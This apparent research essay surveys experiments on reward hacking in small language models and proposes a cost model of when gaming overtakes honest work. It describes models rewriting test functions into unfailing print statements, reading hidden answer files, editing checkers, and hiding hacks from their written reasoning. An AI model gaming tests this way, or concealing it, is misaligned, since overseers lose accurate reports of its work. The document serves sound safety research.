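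The spacing of sizes could also make a steep but gradual change in the mix look like a jump. If ten sizes cover a thousandfold range in equal ratios, each is about 2.2 times as large as the last.

Later work with language models supports the general finding but makes it look less regular. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of small grid puzzles for language models. Training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward, while hidden safety performance stalled or fell. But in *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight language models learned to hack when researchers trained them directly on an exploitable reward. Those two had 3 and 7 billion parameters, but other models of about the same size got better at the actual task instead.

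### An agent that goes back to hacking

The most informative experiment on payoffs is in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026). Wu and Tang trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The models could rewrite the function that tested their code, although no prompt suggested it. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test, whether it passed because it was correct or because the model had rewritten the test function.

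Both models went through the same three phases of training across five random seeds. In about the first 10 steps, they often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still checked the answers, and the models' programs failed them. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts had taught the models what a passing output looks like, though trial and error could also explain the more effective rewrites.

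The table shows the models' results after training. The hack rate comes from tests where the models could still rewrite the test function, and the share of problems solved comes from tests where they could not.

| Model | Could it rewrite tests during training? | Hack rate | Problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | no | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | no | 1.9% | 6.8% |
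| Llama 3.2 3B | yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest work earned a reward too rarely. They first replaced the mix of medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi then kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama, which still solved fewer problems than Phi, did return to hacking.

An easier problem differs from a hard one in many ways, so the researchers also limited how many correct solutions could influence each training update. They set the cap at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 correct solutions out of 256 attempts per step. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and made both models return to hacking sooner.

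With a cap of 10, training can reinforce correct solutions in at most 4% of attempts, however many the model gets right. Each solution that counts still earns the same reward, but honest work as a whole gets less reinforcement. The problems, the model and the exploit stay the same, so the earlier return is good evidence that the relative payoff matters.

These results don't show that the models chose whichever activity had the higher payoff. A rewrite that cannot fail gets full reward every time, so it beats honest work unless the model solves nearly every problem. An agent that knew both payoffs would therefore have hacked on the easier problems too. Training can only reinforce what a model tries, and Phi probably stayed honest because honest work succeeded often enough to displace rewriting before the model found a version that worked.

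The experiment doesn't locate a crossing point in ability either, because the caps vary the payoff to honest work for a given model, not the model's ability. Phi was the better programmer and stayed honest for longer, as we would expect if ability favours honest work, but a comparison of two models from different developers isn't enough to establish that. Wu and Tang also trained two models from one family, Qwen3 4B and 8B, which ended with hack rates of 79.0% and 75.2%. The rates are too close, and two models are too few, to show a switch.

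### Making the exploit harder to find

Experiments can also change how much effort gaming takes. In a version of the word-guessing game Wordle, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* put the answer in a file and hid the file at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level the prompt told the agent where the file was, and at the hardest the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. Hacking fell as the file became harder to find. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 hacked in all 30 runs at the easiest level and in none at any other, even when the file was in the folder where they started.

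That looks like a jump in response to a tiny increase in the effort needed to find the answer. But a prompt that gives the answer's location may also imply permission to read it, so the first step up in difficulty could have changed the models' willingness to read the answer as well as the effort of finding it.

Making the game harder, such as by allowing two guesses instead of six, had the opposite effect. Both results are consistent with hacking depending on how hard it is compared with honest play. Prompts that described higher stakes made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less when given them. Some of these prompts promised rewards and punishments, and others warned the model that another would replace it if it lost. A warning in a prompt may have less effect than a change in the reward a model is trained on.

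The researchers also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering all the earlier games. They repeated this 20 times for each model. A model often needed several games before its first hack, but after that it almost always hacked again. The researchers call hacking "addictive". A hack that takes effort to find only once would produce the same pattern without any change in the model's attitude. Some runs may also have been more prone to hacking from the start.

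Moving the file after the first hack could separate these explanations. An agent that had become more willing to cheat would search for the file again, while one that was only reusing a known location would be no more likely to search for it than before the first hack.

### A few bad examples

*Countdown-Code* shows how much an agent's history matters when the payoffs stay the same. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, such as making 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It returns one file with its answer and another with the code that checks the answer. It can cheat by changing the target or by making the checker accept anything. The reward depends only on the checker, but the researchers can also tell whether the answer is right.

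Before the reward training, the researchers gave the models about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every example that passed the checker, including the roughly 1.2% that contained a cheat. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to solve the puzzles honestly without these examples, but with them it cheated on 96% of the puzzles by the end of training. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the same reward training, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

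In the two models that learned to hack without any examples, hacking rose sharply when honest performance stopped improving. That fits Wu and Tang's account, in which models return to hacking when honest work is rewarded too rarely. But after training on the examples, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B stopped giving correct solutions that they could already produce. Too little reward for honest work can therefore speed up a switch to hacking, but apparently isn't necessary for one.

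The examples also affected which sizes of model hacked. With the original set, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters had the highest hacking rates, while Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20%. With a smaller set in which 5% to 20% of the examples were cheats, the Llama model's rate reached about 80%. A tester who had seen only the first result might have placed the threshold for hacking above 3 billion parameters.

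The researchers then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems, which were short Python functions from HumanEval and harder problems from LeetCode. The table gives the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests.

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

Here harder problems lead to less hacking, whereas on most benchmarks they lead to more. The researchers suggest that hacks are also harder to carry out on LeetCode. In the cost model, difficulty favours gaming only if it raises the cost of honest work by a larger factor than the cost of the exploit. Reading a Wordle answer from a file is as easy with two guesses as with six, but other kinds of hack may get harder as the task does. The two sets of problems differ in more than difficulty, so this is weaker evidence than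 an experiment that varies a single task.

### Penalties on hacks and pressure on written reasoning

An evaluator can also change the payoff by penalising gaming. *Countdown-Code* reduced the reward for a cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. All three penalties kept Qwen2.5-7B's hacking below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and honest performance recovered. The penalties made an honest solution worth more than a cheat, but even the largest left a cheat worth more than a failure, so an agent would still have gained by cheating when it was stuck.

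Wu and Tang based their penalty on a pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with taking shortcuts. In the more effective of two versions, an attempt in which this pattern is stronger than average keeps a fraction 1 − α·σ of its reward, where α is the strength of the penalty and σ rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the pattern gets stronger.

Phi still hacked 84.0% of the time with α = 1, when a penalised attempt keeps up to half its reward. The rate fell to 24.9% with α = 2, when a penalised attempt earns nothing or loses points, and stronger penalties made little further difference. The large drop therefore came as penalised hacks stopped earning reward. Some hacking may have remained because the penalty applies only to attempts with above-average signals, so if every attempt at a problem is a hack, those with weaker signals keep their full reward.

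An agent that is penalised for a sign of gaming, rather than for the gaming itself, can stop showing the sign and continue to game. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During the run, language about hacking fell by 61%, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

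If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start (89 open and 11 silent), there were 126 at the end (80 open and 46 silent). Open hacking would have fallen by only about a tenth, while silent hacking would have quadrupled. Anyone judging the run by the model's written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the silence.

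For the cost models, this means that gaming is rarely a single activity with a single cost. If the evaluator penalizes one form, the agent can switch to a similar one that the evaluator does not measure. The penalty in *Countdown-Code* is harder to avoid because cheating there requires changing a file, and a simple comparison with the original reveals the change.

### A sudden change in training

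In several of these experiments, hacking rises sharply within a few dozen training steps. Learning alone can produce a sudden change over time. The cost models instead predict a sudden change in behavior between agents of different ability, once each has settled on its best choice.

Suppose gaming has a slightly higher payoff than honest work, and each training step multiplies the odds of gaming by 1.5. The payoffs and the model's skill stay constant.

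| Share of gaming at the start | Step at which it passes 10% | Step at which it passes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 23 |
| 0.0001% | 29 | 40 |

In the last row, gaming is very rare for more than 20 steps and then takes over in 11. The starting share determines when gaming takes over but not how quickly. *Countdown-Code* reports roughly this pattern for Llama 3.2 3B when it was given different proportions of cheating examples. Hacking came earlier with more cheating examples, but the final rate was about 80% in every case. Two Qwen models fit less well, because with the lowest proportion of cheating examples they also levelled off at a lower rate.

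Ability can also affect how soon a model starts gaming without affecting how much it games in the end. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trained models on a deliberately exploitable reward. Models that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner than those that didn't, but both kinds ended up close to the maximum. Stopping the training early would therefore make reasoning appear to increase hacking, even though the difference almost disappears with more training.

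The length of training can change the apparent shape of the switch. Suppose every agent starts with a 1% chance of gaming, and each training step multiplies the odds of gaming by (A/16)^0.1, where A is the agent's ability. Gaming then grows only in agents above the crossing point of 16.

| Training steps | Ability at which gaming reaches 50% | Increase in ability from 10% to 90% gaming |
|---|---|---|
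| 10 | 1,584 | 81-fold |
| 100 | 25 | 1.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 1.04-fold |

After 10 training steps, a tester would see a gentle slope and a crossing point a hundred times too high. After 1,000 steps, the same agents would seem to jump at almost exactly the right place. To compare the results with a cost model, a tester has to train each agent until its behaviour stops changing.

### The missing experiment

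Pan and colleagues varied ability without measuring the cost of honest work or gaming, and Wu and Tang varied payoffs without testing a range of abilities. Nobody seems to have estimated both costs at several abilities, used them to predict A* and the steepness of the switch, and then tested those predictions on stronger agents.

In the running example, a tester who measured both costs at A = 1 and A = 4 and extended the trend would predict a crossing at A = 16. The steepness also depends on the curvature, which the tester could estimate by asking the agent for more of each activity. If two units cost 2.8 times as much as one, p is about 1.5, and the steepness is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The model then predicts that an agent that needs a fixed score will spend 20% of its effort on gaming at A = 4, 50% at A = 16 and 80% at A = 64.

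Changing the reward would make this test much harder to pass by luck. If each unit of gaming earned twice as many points, the crossing point should move from 16 to 4, and if it earned half as many, to 64. A prediction that held at all three settings would be strong evidence for the cost model, because a single switch near A = 16 could have many causes. The tester could also adjust the reward to bring a distant crossing within the range of existing models.

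Every agent would need to know the exploit in advance, or the results would partly measure each agent's ability to find it. The tester should also train copies of each agent from different starting points, for instance by giving one copy no examples of cheating and another copy many, as *Countdown-Code* did. If the copies end up gaming the same amount, the payoffs explain it. If they don't, an agent of that ability has more than one stable way to behave, and a developer can't use a single A* to predict which one they will get.
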